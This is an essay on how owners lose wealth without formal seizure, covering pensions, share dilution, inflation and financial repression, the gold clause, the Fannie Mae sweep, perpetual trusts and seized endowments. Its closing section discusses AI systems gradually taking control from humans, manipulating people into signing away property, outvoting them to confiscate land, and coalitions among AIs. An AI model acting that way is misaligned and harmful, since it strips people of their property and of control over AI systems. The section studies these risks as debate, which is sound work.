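*Retraite à 64 ans* (Yehaiten, 2026) describes the Senate's vote for a retirement age of 64 as mainly symbolic, because the Assembly was unlikely to accept it. The article also cites Pierre Moscovici, a former head of the state audit office, who estimates the pension deficit at €6 billion now and €30–40 billion by 2050. *Budget 2027 de la Sécurité sociale* (Jacquot, 2026) reports that on 26 November negotiators from the two chambers failed to agree on the budget. An Assembly committee then rejected it again, and deputies were due to resume the debate on 8 December.

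### Who makes the payers pay?

Few workers decide whether to support the old. Employers deduct the contribution before they pay wages, and the tax office prosecutes employers who keep the money. Payroll taxes provided about 91% of the American retirement fund's income in 2025, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees. Employers gain only by staying out of legal trouble when they collect the money, and tax officials are paid to enforce the rules. Politicians can change those rules, so retirees depend on politicians who want their votes or expect trouble if they cut pensions.

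Inflation lets them reduce it more quietly, if they leave the amount unchanged while prices rise.

Judges can stop a pension cut when a constitution lets them, as they did in Illinois, and they depend less on retirees' votes or goodwill than politicians do. But they draw public pensions themselves. The Illinois law of 2013 cut four of the state's five pension schemes and spared only the judges' own. The constitutional clause the justices relied on to stop the law also protects their scheme.

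## How can owners lose their wealth without a seizure?

Like pensioners, people who own shares, bonds or bank deposits can lose wealth while still holding the same number of shares or dollars. This can happen when a company issues more shares, prices rise faster than interest, or a government changes the terms. Some of these losses are ordinary bad luck, but they look more like expropriation when whoever made the change also gained by it.

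### New shares at a low price

A company has 1 million shares worth $10 each. A retired engineer owns 100,000 of them, a 10% stake worth $1 million. The controlling owner chose the directors, and they sell him 1 million new shares at $2 each.

The company was worth $10 million and now has another $2 million in cash, so its 2 million shares are worth $6 each. The engineer's shares have fallen in value from $1 million to $600,000, and she now has 5% of the votes. If the controlling owner held 60% of the old shares, he lost $2.4 million on those and made $4 million on the new ones. His net gain of $1.6 million came from the other shareholders, who lost the same amount.

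He took nothing out of the company, unlike a controlling owner who buys a company warehouse too cheaply. The engineer's shares lost value because he paid too little for his. If he had paid $10 a share, her percentage would still have halved, but her shares would have kept their value.

The oldest defence is the pre-emption right, which lets shareholders buy new shares in proportion to their existing stakes, at the price everyone else pays. The engineer could buy 100,000 new shares for $200,000. She would then own 200,000 shares worth $1.2 million, equal to her original $1 million plus the $200,000 she paid. If she doesn't have $200,000, she may be able to sell the right to someone who does, but not every company allows that.

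A more serious problem is that she may not know what the shares are worth. If an unlisted company offers new shares at $6, they could be worth $10 or $2. If they are worth $10 and the controlling owner buys the whole issue, she loses $200,000 by staying out. If they are worth $2 and she is the only buyer, she loses about $327,000 by taking part. The controlling owner knows more about the company, so he can buy when the shares are worth more than the price and stay out when they are worth less.

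Fried and Spamann (2020), in *Cheap-stock tunneling around preemptive rights*, conclude that pre-emption rights make this kind of dilution harder but can't prevent it when outsiders can't judge the price. The rights stop the most extreme cases, such as selling shares worth $10 for $2. Fried and Spamann think this gap in protection helps explain why investors and regulators add other safeguards, including limits on new issues and the power to veto them. Fried (2021), in *Rights Offers and Delaware Law*, argues that even rich, expert outsiders can lose in an offer open to all shareholders, and that judges should examine such offers more closely.

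Still, Bulgaria's experience suggests that legal protection against dilution can help a lot. Before the country changed its securities law in 2002, minority shareholders rarely took part in new share issues and suffered severe dilution. Afterwards they took part equally, and share valuations more than doubled, relative to safer firms, at the firms where the risk of dilution had been greatest.

### Who pays for inflation?

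Someone puts $100,000 into a bond that pays 2% a year, and prices rise by 7% a year. After one year she has $102,000, which buys what $95,327 bought before. If she reinvests the interest at the same rate for ten years, the share of her buying power that remains is

(1.02 / 1.07)¹⁰ ≈ 0.62

If a saver starts with $100,000 and keeps the interest, she ends up with about $122,000, but after inflation it buys only what $62,000 did at the start. If she spends the interest each year, she still has $100,000, but it buys only what $51,000 did.

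Inflation moves wealth from lenders to borrowers, who repay their debts in dollars that buy less. *Inflation and the Redistribution of Nominal Wealth* (Doepke and Schneider, 2006) estimates how a moderate bout of inflation would move wealth between American households, based on the assets they owned and the debts they owed in fixed dollars. Rich, old households would lose most because they owned most of the bonds, while young, middle-class households with fixed-rate mortgages would gain most. The government would also gain, partly at the expense of foreigners who had lent to it. The earlier *Real Effects of Inflation Through the Redistribution of Nominal Wealth* (Schneider and Doepke, 2005) found that the middle class gained at the expense of the poor as well as the rich.

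Germany paid for much of the First World War by borrowing from its own citizens, and afterwards printed money. By November 1923 prices had risen so far that the government introduced a new mark worth a trillion old ones. Its war debt of about 154 billion marks was worth roughly 15 pfennigs in the new currency. People who lived on savings accounts, government bonds or mortgages they had granted lost almost everything, and so did many charities and universities. Farmers and industrialists with large debts gained.

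Children also lost money. German law required guardians to invest a child's money in supposedly safe assets, such as government bonds and good mortgages, so a guardian who obeyed the law could lose nearly all of it.

Some lenders recovered part of their money. Late in 1923 Germany's highest civil court ruled that borrowers could not pay off old mortgages in worthless marks. A 1925 law restored mortgages to 25% of their original value. The government set a much lower basic rate for its own bonds, 2.5%, though people who had held theirs since before July 1920 could get more.

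Russians had built up savings in the 1980s partly because there was little in the shops to buy. The government freed most prices in January 1992, and they rose about 26-fold by the end of the year. Apart from a little interest, a pensioner's 5,000 roubles in the state savings bank then bought only what about 190 roubles had bought a year earlier. A 1995 law promised to restore these savings, but governments have paid only part of the compensation and keep postponing the rest. Many of the same pensioners got their state-owned flats for free, and the flats kept their value much better than the savings.

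Inflation after 2021 was far milder, but it also hurt the old most. *Who Bears the Costs of Inflation?* (Pallotti and colleagues, 2023) estimates its effects on households in the euro area. The average cost was about 3% of income in France and 8% in Germany. Some retirees lost as much as 14%, while roughly half of people aged 25 to 44 gained. The effects differed mainly because of how much each household owned or owed in fixed amounts of money. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2023 that each extra percentage point of unexpected inflation cut public debt by about 0.6% of GDP in countries where that debt was above half of GDP.

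American retirees had some protection from inflation, since Social Security payments rise with prices and went up by 8.7% for 2023. Private pensions with no such adjustment lost purchasing power.

### When savers can see the inflation coming

Savers who expect 7% inflation won't willingly lend at 2%. Financial repression stops them from getting a better rate. The government may cap the interest banks pay, or have its central bank hold down the rate on government bonds. It can also make banks and pension funds buy those bonds, and ban people from moving money abroad, where they might earn more.

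The United States did most of this in the 1940s. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2014) describes how the Federal Reserve bought and sold government bonds until 1951 to keep interest on the longest ones at no more than 2.5%. Other rules stopped banks from paying interest on current accounts and capped it on savings accounts. Americans also could not hold gold coins or bars as savings from 1933 until the end of 1974.

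In 1951 the Treasury offered bondholders a slightly higher rate, 2.75%, if they swapped their bonds for ones that they couldn't sell to anyone else and that lasted more than 29 years. William McChesney Martin, a Treasury official who soon afterwards became the Federal Reserve's chairman, told its policymakers that some people would think this was a "trick issue", and agreed that it was.

When the interest rate is below inflation, the government's debt shrinks in real terms. Reinhart and Sbrancia measure the yearly gain as

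debt as a share of GDP × the negative real interest rate

If bonds pay 2% and inflation is 5%, the real rate is 1.02/1.05 − 1, or about −2.9%. With debt at 80% of GDP, the government gains about 2.3% of GDP in a year. If savers could have earned 2% above inflation in a free market, their full loss is larger, at about 3.9% of GDP.

Reinhart and Sbrancia collected records of government debt in 12 countries, mostly for 1945 to 1980. For each year they averaged the interest rates on all of a government's debts, giving larger debts more weight, and adjusted the result for inflation. In the advanced economies the real rate was negative in about half of the years. In those years the American and British governments gained between 2% and 3.5% of GDP a year. (An earlier version by Reinhart and Sbrancia, from 2011, had put it at 3% to 4%.)

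Nobody knows what real interest rate a free market would have produced, so the economists tried 1%, 2% and 3%. On those assumptions, governments saved between 1% and 5% of GDP a year over the whole period, depending on the country. At 2.1% of GDP a year, the top of the American range, the savings over 36 years add up to 76% of one year's GDP.

They also estimated how much inflation people had expected, which is hard to do for those years. Inflation was far above expectations in only a minority of the years when governments gained, so most of the gain seems to have come from controls. Savers could have forecast inflation perfectly and still lost money, at least until the 1970s, when unexpected inflation mattered more.

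Argentina's real interest rate averaged about −21%, compared with roughly −2% in Britain, but in the years when rates were negative its government gained about the same share of GDP as Britain's. Argentines had stopped lending to the government in pesos and moved money abroad despite the controls. By the early 1980s most of the government's debt was foreign, which inflation at home couldn't shrink, and it defaulted in 1982.

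Acalin and Ball (2023), in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?*, give some support to the view that low real interest rates helped reduce American public debt, which fell to 23% of GDP by 1974. They estimate that it would have fallen only to 74% without surprise inflation, the control of bond rates before 1951, and budget surpluses, not counting interest payments. Taxpayers funded the surpluses, so savers' losses explain only part of the difference.

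### The gold clause

Many American bonds had long contained a gold clause, which protected lenders against a weaker dollar by promising payment in gold coin or its value. In 1933 Congress cancelled these clauses, and early in 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35. If the clauses had still been in force, a $10,000 debt would have risen to about $16,930.

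Bondholders sued, and in February 1935 the US Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. It held that private contracts couldn't limit Congress's power over money. *Perry v. United States* concerned the government's own bonds. The Court held that Congress had no right to break the government's promise to pay in gold, but that John Perry, who owned a $10,000 bond, had shown no loss. The law wouldn't have let him keep the gold, and because prices had fallen, $10,000 in paper money still bought at least as much as when the government issued the bond. That August, Congress barred most further lawsuits over the gold clauses.

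The case for the change was strong. Prices had collapsed in the Depression, and adding 69% to the debts of railways, farmers and cities would have bankrupted many of them, which wouldn't have helped their lenders much. But the lenders had asked for the clause because they feared a devaluation, and it didn't protect them when one came.

### The sweep of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders. Congress created both companies, but private investors own shares in them. When house prices crashed in 2008, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) took control of them as their conservator. The Treasury promised them money and in return received the right to buy 79.9% of their ordinary shares for almost nothing, along with special shares that paid a 10% dividend.

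At first the companies couldn't afford the dividend, so they borrowed from the Treasury to pay it. In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with a payment of everything the companies were worth above a small reserve. The other shareholders kept their shares but could no longer hope for a dividend, and those shares lost about $1.6 billion in value on the day of the change.

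The companies soon became very profitable. In 2013 they paid the Treasury $130 billion, when the old dividend would have been $19 billion, according to the appeal opinion in *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (FindLaw). By the end of 2022 they had paid $151.2 billion more than under the old terms.

The shareholders mostly lost in court at first. The law that created the FHFA bars judges from restraining its work as conservator. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the law also let the agency act in the public's interest even if this wasn't best for the companies, a power no private trustee has. The Court added that the agency could reasonably have thought the sweep would serve the public.

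One claim survived, for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract. The first jury couldn't agree, but a second found for the shareholders in 2023 and awarded them $612.4 million, or $812 million with interest. An appeals court upheld this on 24 July 2026. It rejected the FHFA's argument that the law gave it too much discretion to leave room for a duty of good faith. The judges thought wide discretion made such a duty more important, which Abboud, in *D.C. Circuit Review*, finds the most interesting part of the case. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review* reports that the court refused in October to rehear the case.

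The award is about 0.5% of the extra money the Treasury received, though the shareholders could not have claimed all of that money because the Treasury had its own stake. One group had asked for $48 billion back. The judges refused because that would have interfered with the conservator's powers, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026).

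The sweep itself stands, and the judges could award damages for it partly because nobody could have expected it. They noted that if the FHFA sold new shares and swept the profits again, the buyers could not call this unprecedented. They also held that the right to damages passes with the shares, so a retiree who sold in 2012 after the price fell gets nothing, and the current owner of her shares gets the money.

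Ordinary shareholders may be diluted next. The companies no longer pay the Treasury in cash, but their profits still add to what they owe it, now about $388 billion. The investor Michael Burry said in October 2026 that converting this claim into ordinary shares could dilute existing ordinary shareholders by at least 90%. He had just sold his ordinary shares and bought a class that ranks above them, so he had some financial interest in the argument.

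### Why savers rarely revolt

If a government took $600 from every $20,000 savings account, people would notice at once. If the account pays 3 percentage points a year less than inflation, the owner loses about as much in a year, but the balance on her statement goes up. Reinhart and Sbrancia point out that most voters can't easily see this tax, while they do see spending cuts and higher income taxes.

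A wage survey published in 1986 by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler offers some evidence that people judge the two differently. It found that 62% of people thought it unfair for a firm to cut pay by 7% when there was no inflation, but only 22% objected to a 5% rise when inflation was 12%, although workers lose about the same purchasing power either way.

A saver who does notice usually has nobody to sue, because the bank has paid what it promised. Her loss is also too small to organise around, and the borrowers who gain also vote. Even the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders, who had a clear date and culprit, and hedge funds to pay for lawyers, needed 13 years.

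Taking wealth through inflation works less well when inflation is fast, because people resist. German savers formed associations and a small political party to demand their money back, and in 2024 voters in many countries turned against governments that had presided over high prices. A real loss of 3% a year for 20 years takes almost half of someone's savings, but the loss in any single year is unlikely to bring down a government.

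### Can owners move their money?

Savers don't have to keep their money in ordinary bonds. They can buy shares in companies, which can raise their prices with inflation, or put money abroad. They can also buy indexed bonds, which pay a fixed rate on top of inflation. Britain has sold these since 1981 and the United States since 1997.

Shares helped their owners after the Second World War, when the extra return on shares over bonds almost doubled (Sbrancia, 2012, *A Study of Debt and Inflation During a Period of Financial Repression*). But the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of household-held stock, and a retiree who may need her money next year has good reason not to put it all in shares. Being rich isn't enough protection either, since the rich, old households in Doepke and Schneider's study were the ones that held the bonds.

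Foreign assets protect people who can get money out of the country. Argentines hold well over $200 billion in dollars and other foreign assets, much of it outside the country's banks. The people who do this tend to have business abroad, a good accountant or spare cash to change into dollars. Pensioners with one bank account usually have none of these. A government that wants to borrow cheaply also has a reason to stop people from buying foreign assets or moving money abroad wherever it can.

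Inflation-indexed bonds come closest to protecting owners from inflation, but the government that issues them also measures inflation. From 2007 Argentina published inflation figures that were far too low, which reduced what it owed on its indexed bonds. Adopting a better measure can also reduce payments. In 2020 Britain announced that from 2030 the index behind its bonds would follow a better measure of inflation, which usually rises more slowly. If the gap is one percentage point a year, a payment due 20 years after the change will be about 18% smaller. Three large pension schemes challenged the change in court and lost in 2022, and the government offered bondholders no compensation.

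Indexed bonds can also fall in price. In 2022, when American inflation was at its highest in 40 years, indexed Treasury bonds lost about 12% because interest rates rose quickly. Owners who had to sell that year missed the promised protection they would have received by waiting for their bonds to mature.

### Who has a reason to keep money sound?

In most rich countries, a central bank is responsible for controlling inflation. Its officials earn the same salary at 2% inflation as at 7%, so they work mainly for their reputations and out of a sense of duty. The government that appoints them is usually the country's largest debtor and can gain from higher inflation or lower interest rates. Long terms of office are supposed to let officials ignore this incentive.

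In 2025 President Donald Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's governors, over claims about her mortgages, which she denied. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court refused to let him remove her immediately, because he hadn't given her the fair procedure the law required (Campbell, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Cook to remain at Federal Reserve*). A finance minister who will need to borrow again also has some reason to protect savers, but less reason if the law forces pension funds to lend to him.

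## How long does property obey the dead?

Dead people can't vote, sue, lend to the government or find out what happened to their money, and in law they no longer own anything. But if they left money in trust, the trustee still has to follow their instructions, sometimes against the wishes of the people who now benefit from it. Lawyers call this dead-hand control.

Dead owners can have strong control over their property. A Massachusetts man, Wilbur Claflin, left money in trust for his son Adelbert, who would get $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. Adelbert asked for all of it early. Nobody else had a claim to the money, but in 1889 the state's highest court refused because his father hadn't wanted him to have it yet. Most American courts still take roughly this view, though English courts would have let him have the money. Many American trusts also contain a clause that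 stops beneficiaries from selling their interest and creditors from taking it (Sitkoff 2003, *Trust Law, Corporate Law, and Capital Market Efficiency*).

### One lifetime and 21 years

Medieval English landowners could entail an estate, so that it passed down the family and no heir could sell it for good. By the late 15th century, lawyers could break an entail with a sham lawsuit, in which the heir deliberately lost the land to a friend, who returned it free of the entail. Landowners later responded with the strict settlement, which gave the eldest son the land only for his lifetime and entailed it on a grandson not yet born. When the grandson turned 21, he and his father could break the entail, so the father usually offered him an income in return for tying up the land for another generation. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) draws on these devices for lessons about trusts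 that never end. One lesson is that the founder's plan lasted only while each new heir accepted the bargain.

Judges developed the rule against perpetuities, which grew out of a 1682 case, to limit how far into the future an owner could control property. Under the rule, a future right to property is valid only if it is certain from the start to become definite, or to fail, no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect.

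Suppose a woman leaves a fund to her son Tom for life, and then to those of his children who reach 21. This is valid, since any child of Tom's will turn 21 within 21 years of his death (the law allows extra time for a pregnancy). If she writes 25 instead of 21, the gift to the children is void. Tom could have another baby after she dies and then die the next day, and the baby would turn 25 more than 21 years after his death. The gift is void even if Tom is 80, because under the traditional rule any possibility of exceeding the time limit, however unlikely, is enough.

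*Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach 2005) gives two reasons for the rule against perpetuities. It ensured that somebody could eventually sell the land, and it stopped people from making arrangements for a future they couldn't foresee. In effect, an owner could provide for every family member she knew, and for the next generation until it grew up. The first reason mostly no longer applies, because trustees can now normally sell what they hold and reinvest the money.

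From the 1950s, many American states made the rule against perpetuities less absurd. Some told judges to wait and see whether a child was actually born, rather than strike down a gift because one might be. About half the states eventually adopted a version that allows 90 years. Then, within about 20 years, many of them gave up the policy of limiting how long the dead can control property.

### Why American states gave up the rule

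South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983 with a single sentence. Kraning argues in *Trust the Process* that legislators apparently wanted to help a gold-mining company that had operated for more than a century, and weren't trying to attract trusts.

Congress made the change valuable by accident. In 1986 it taxed transfers that skip a generation, but let each person put $1 million into a trust free of that tax, a limit that had risen to nearly $13 million by 2023. The exemption lasted as long as the trust did, and state law determined how long a trust could last. In a book on Delaware trusts, Richard Nenno calculated that $1 million growing by 5% a year for a century becomes about $131.5 million untaxed, but only $10.4 million if the family pays 47% every 25 years. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach quote his figures but doubt his assumptions.

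Delaware abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts in 1995, and the bill's official summary said that South Dakota and two other states had a competitive advantage. Other states soon followed. Donors could already choose another state's law by appointing a bank there as trustee, so the main effect of keeping the rule was to lose business to other states.

To estimate how much money moved, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used the annual reports that banks and other institutional trustees file with federal regulators. They compared how trust assets changed between 1985 and 2003 in states that abolished the rule and in states that kept it, allowing for nationwide trends, permanent differences between states and other changes in trust law. Abolition raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average. For comparison, the average state had $19 billion in 2003. Across the 17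 states that had abolished the rule, the increase comes to roughly $100 billion, or about a tenth of all the trust money in the reports.

The total is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of $11 billion to $200 billion, and the reports don't show whether the money came from new trusts or from old ones that moved. A bank merger could also make money seem to change states when it hadn't. But mergers should raise the number of accounts as well as the assets. The two law professors found that the average account grew by about $200,000, which suggests that rich families really had moved their business.

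All of the observable gain in trust business went to states that didn't tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. Those states therefore collected little or no tax from the new business, but their banks and lawyers earned fees. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimate the fees at up to $1 billion a year and conclude that local bankers and lawyers drove the change.

Donors seem to have set up perpetual trusts more to avoid tax than to control their descendants forever. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006), in *Perpetuities or Taxes*, found that states that had abolished the rule against perpetuities before 1986 gained no extra trust business from it until the generation-skipping transfer tax arrived that year. This is fairly good evidence for the tax motive, though perhaps few donors had heard before then that a perpetual trust was possible. Affection can't explain much, since the first people to benefit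 from the longer duration are typically great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6% of the donor's genes.

States are still competing to let trusts last longer. Minnesota has allowed trusts to last 500 years since August 2025, and Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* counts more than 30 other states that already allowed more than 90 years. Texas now allows 300, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026*. Trust companies in South Dakota, a state with fewer than a million people, held $607 billion in 2021, up from $104 billion ten years earlier. Kraning attributes this to several advantages, including secrecy and the lack of an income tax, so much of the money would probably be there even if the state required trusts to end.

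Since 2007, South Dakota has also let a trustee with enough discretion move a trust's assets into a new trust with different terms. Many perpetual trusts let each generation decide whether to continue the trust, so the tax exemption may outlast the donor's instructions.

### Franklin's 200-year plan

When Benjamin Franklin died in April 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he had made his career. He wanted the funds to operate for 200 years, which the law permits because a charity can last forever. The will, as published by ExplorePAHistory, required Boston's elected officials and the ministers of three churches to lend the money at 5% to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship in the town. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the loan each year, and the managers would lend the repayments out again.

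Franklin's forecast is ordinary compound interest:

£1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ £131,500

Franklin rounded this down to £131,000, in a passage quoted by the Raab Collection. Nenno's million grows by the same factor. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another century. Growing by a factor of 131 again, the £31,000 would become £4,061,000, of which the city would get £1,061,000 and the state £3 million. Franklin left the use of that money to their discretion, "not presuming to carry my views further" (quoted in When and Where in Boston's *Franklin Fund is established*).

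The plan needed a steady supply of young craftsmen who wanted loans and repaid them. But factories replaced many of their workshops, fewer people served apprenticeships, and some borrowers defaulted. After a century Boston had about $391,000, two thirds of the forecast, which Appalachian State University's *Ben's Life and Will* gives as $582,000. Philadelphia had only about $90,000.

In 1990 Boston's fund held about $4.5 million (Woltman 1990, *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*), a quarter of the roughly $18 million Franklin had forecast, converted at the exchange rate of his day. For Philadelphia, Woltman gives about $520,000, while the blog Mr. Gadfly gives more than $2 million. Both may be right, because under Franklin's formula the city's share of $2 million would be about $522,000 and the rest would belong to Pennsylvania.

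The managers obeyed Franklin loosely. Boston used money from the fund's first century to found a trade school, and by the 1940s Philadelphia was lending mainly for mortgages. Some of his descendants sued for the Philadelphia money around 1890 and lost. He would probably have approved of the trade school, but his scheme for apprentices had mostly ended long before the 200 years were up.

### Changing a dead person's instructions

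Courts can change a charitable trust under a doctrine called cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning roughly "as near as possible". Traditionally, they could do this only if the donor's purpose had become impossible, impracticable or illegal, but many American states now also allow it if the purpose has become wasteful. For example, a judge might let a fund for a town's smallpox patients pay for vaccinations. Judges can also change practical instructions, such as where a museum must stand, if following them would defeat the donor's purpose.

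It is hard to say when a gift becomes wasteful. Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left oil shares worth around $10 million to help the needy and support other charities in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. Four years later Shell bought the oil company, and the gift was then worth more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court in 1984 for permission to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby.

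Marin's officials and California's attorney general objected. In 1986 the judge refused the request, because Marin still had needs that the money could meet, and Buck's purpose wasn't impossible just because the money might do more good elsewhere. The foundation gave up the fund, and a new one in Marin took it over. Buck's wishes prevailed, but a county that wanted to keep the money had helped defend them.

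Albert Barnes was less successful. He filled a gallery outside Philadelphia with Renoirs, Cézannes and Matisses, and ordered that after his death the pictures should stay exactly where they hung and never be lent or sold. He died in 1951. By 2002 his foundation was running out of money, and it asked a judge for permission to move to the centre of Philadelphia. Three large charities had promised to help it raise $150 million if it moved. The judge agreed in 2004, and the new gallery opened in 2012 with the pictures arranged as Barnes had left them. Former students and neighbours objected, but the courts held that they had no right to sue.

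In most American states the attorney general enforces charitable trusts, because beneficiaries such as a school's future pupils can't. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left his company's shares to a trust for a school for poor children. In July 2002 the trustees, who had more than half of the school's money in the company, announced that they might sell it. They owned about 31% of the shares but controlled 77% of the votes. The news raised the share price from $62.50 to $78.30 and alarmed people in the town of Hershey, where many worked at the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor that year, persuaded a judge to block the sale temporarily. The trustees gave up, and the price fell to $65.

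In 2008, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff compared these movements with what the shares would probably have done otherwise. They estimated that stopping the sale cost shareholders a total of about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the school's trust. Share prices don't account for the jobs that a buyer might have cut, so the estimate doesn't measure the full effect on Pennsylvania. But Fisher's duty was to the school, whose pupils, unlike the townspeople, couldn't vote. Hershey's own wishes don't settle the matter, because he hadn't forbidden a sale but had built the town as well as the school.

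### When governments take endowments

Courts change one trust at a time. Governments have sometimes cancelled thousands, usually when they needed money.

Many medieval English donors gave land to monasteries in return for prayers. Others endowed chantries, which paid priests to say masses for the donor's soul. Henry VIII's parliament gave him the smaller monasteries in 1536 and confirmed his right to the larger ones in 1539. By 1540 none were left. In 1547, under his son Edward VI, parliament abolished more than 2,000 chantries on the ground that such masses were superstitious. Some donors' families had already taken back chantry land.

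The Crown sold much of the land to pay for wars, which gave the buyers a reason to oppose returning it. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she had to let them keep the land.

France did much the same. In November 1789 the National Assembly put the property of the church, perhaps a tenth of the country's land, at the nation's disposal, and promised to pay the clergy and look after the poor. It then issued paper money backed by the land. The economist Turgot had supplied an argument for this decades earlier, when he wrote that if everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, people would eventually have to knock the tombs down to grow food. In 1801 the Pope promised Napoleon that he wouldn't disturb the people who had bought church land.

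Under Islamic law an owner can create a waqf, a permanent endowment that dedicates property to a mosque, a school, a fountain or his own family. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 2001 that rich officials often did this to protect their wealth, because a ruler who seized sacred property looked impious. Even so, the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II seized many endowments in the 1470s to support his cavalry. His successor gave much of the land back after 1481, partly to win over the families and religious scholars who had lost it.

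Modernising governments took control of Islamic endowments, known as waqfs. Egypt's ruler Muhammad Ali took over endowed farmland in the early 19th century, and Turkey put its endowments under a government department in 1924. In Kuran's view, waqfs had become too rigid to provide what growing cities needed. When Egypt abolished family endowments in 1952, it generally gave the property outright to the living beneficiaries. Many of them therefore gained when the founders' instructions lapsed.

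### Why do the living obey?

Most professional trustees earn fees for as long as the trust lasts, which gives them a reason to resist an impatient heir like Adelbert Claflin. But a government can offer them more than the dead can. Henry VIII gave pensions to monks who surrendered their monasteries, and executed several abbots he thought had defied him.

Beneficiaries can sue if a court is willing to overrule whoever took the property. The monks had no such court because Parliament had changed the law. Thousands of northerners rebelled unsuccessfully in 1536, partly to save the monasteries.

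People who plan to leave gifts might defend the gifts others have left. Henry VIII, who had overridden other donors' wishes, left land to pay priests at Windsor to say masses for him for as long as the world lasted. He evidently expected his own wishes to be followed, but within a year of his death parliament had condemned such masses, and they soon stopped at Windsor too. Donors will defend a kind of gift only while enough of them still want to make it, and even then they may care more about cheap land or lower taxes.

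States that want trust business have more reason to leave property alone than the rulers who seized monasteries did. If South Dakota seized one family's trust, other families would move theirs within weeks, whereas a monastery couldn't move its fields to France. The federal government is harder to escape, though. Congress created the tax exemption that made perpetual trusts popular, and could end it.

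Some endowments survived the confiscations because powerful people wanted what they provided. Henry could have taken the Oxford and Cambridge colleges under an act of 1545 but spared them, and they went on training clergymen and officials. He gave St Bartholomew's Hospital to the City of London, which needed somewhere to treat the sick poor. But monasteries had also fed the poor and housed travellers, so being useful to people without influence wasn't enough.

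This explanation is hard to test, because anything that has lasted 500 years is bound to be useful to somebody by now. The gifts that survived are also a poor sample of those that were made. A college keeps its own archives, while a small fund to buy bread for a village's widows may leave only a painted board in the church. When commissioners surveyed nearly 29,000 English charities between 1818 and 1837, they found many whose money or land had disappeared. Franklin's funds are well known partly because he was famous, and nobody knows how many similar gifts town treasurers spent within 20 years.

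Those who enforced dead people's instructions usually benefited. Marin County kept Buck's money, and South Dakota's trust companies earn fees every year. Boston's officials ran Franklin's fund for two centuries and got a trade school for their city.

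## Which protections need human enforcers and coalitions?

Every enforcer described so far has been human and has had a reason to act. The aunt sues on behalf of her niece, and the trust company wants to keep earning fees. The comparison with retirees works only if the AIs that replaced these enforcers would also have a reason to act, which depends partly on who gives them orders.

A government could staff its registries, courts and police with AI systems that obey a president or a parliament. Humans would still decide whether to enforce the rules, though far fewer of them than today, so this would not be AI dominance. Alternatively, the AI systems could act for themselves and decide whether a human's claim counts at all. Control might gradually pass from humans to independent AIs without anyone noticing when, for example if a minister kept signing decisions she could no longer understand.

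### Affection

A mother who leaves her daughter's savings alone out of affection needs no outside enforcer, so she would presumably go on doing so if AIs ran the courts, whoever commanded them. But affection within a family mainly protects the savings from relatives. If a stranger takes the money, the mother has to ask a court or the police for help, and her love for her daughter gives an AI judge no reason to provide it.

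If humans commanded the AIs, those in charge would look after their own families but would care much less about several billion strangers. Today a government that wanted to empty pensioners' accounts would need thousands of clerks, many of whom have a parent with such an account.

Independent AIs would need some affection of their own for humans. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, discusses this in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP. He thinks AIs will probably love humans somewhat as people love dogs, at least at first, because Anthropic's model Claude already does. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that Claude's fondness is little evidence about other companies' models. Assadi conceded this, and he also expects AIs' values to drift as people copy some systems more than others, so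 he doesn't rest his case on affection.

Even lasting affection might not protect property. People who love a dog feed it and pay the vet, but they don't let it own property. AIs that were fond of humans could likewise take their assets and still look after them very well.

AIs might not need to take the assets. Parents can often change what a five-year-old wants by pointing out consequences she hadn't thought of. A far more capable AI might do the same to an adult, who would then willingly sign away his shares. The law partly protects children from this by ignoring their signatures. If it ignored adults' signatures too, someone else would have to manage their property.

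### Would AIs expect their own turn?

Young workers could gain a lot of money by voting to confiscate pensioners' savings. According to critics of the retirement comparison, young workers don't do this because they hope to retire themselves, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise against old people who already have wealth and influence. The critics think only the difficulty of organising would restrain AIs, and that it wouldn't restrain them for long if they are much cleverer than people.

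AIs wouldn't have to use violence. If they could vote and greatly outnumbered humans, they could tax land so heavily that no human could afford to keep any.

Defenders of the comparison reply that a group doesn't do something merely because its members would profit. AIs that agreed to rob humans would have to trust each other not to rob a smaller group of AIs later. Other Americans could outvote the Amish and take their farms, but they don't. Secure property may suit everyone if nobody knows who will be powerful later and everyone either dislikes risk or gains from investment and trade. Critics ask how much AIs would dislike risk and how much they would specialise, which nobody knows yet. The Amish also aren't a very close parallel, since they work hard, sell food and pay most taxes.

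Assadi tries to show that AIs would have something like a retirement ahead of them. He imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C in order of increasing ability, which all work while humans live off their own property. If B and C proposed to rob the humans, A ought to object, because the robbery would leave A as the weakest group.

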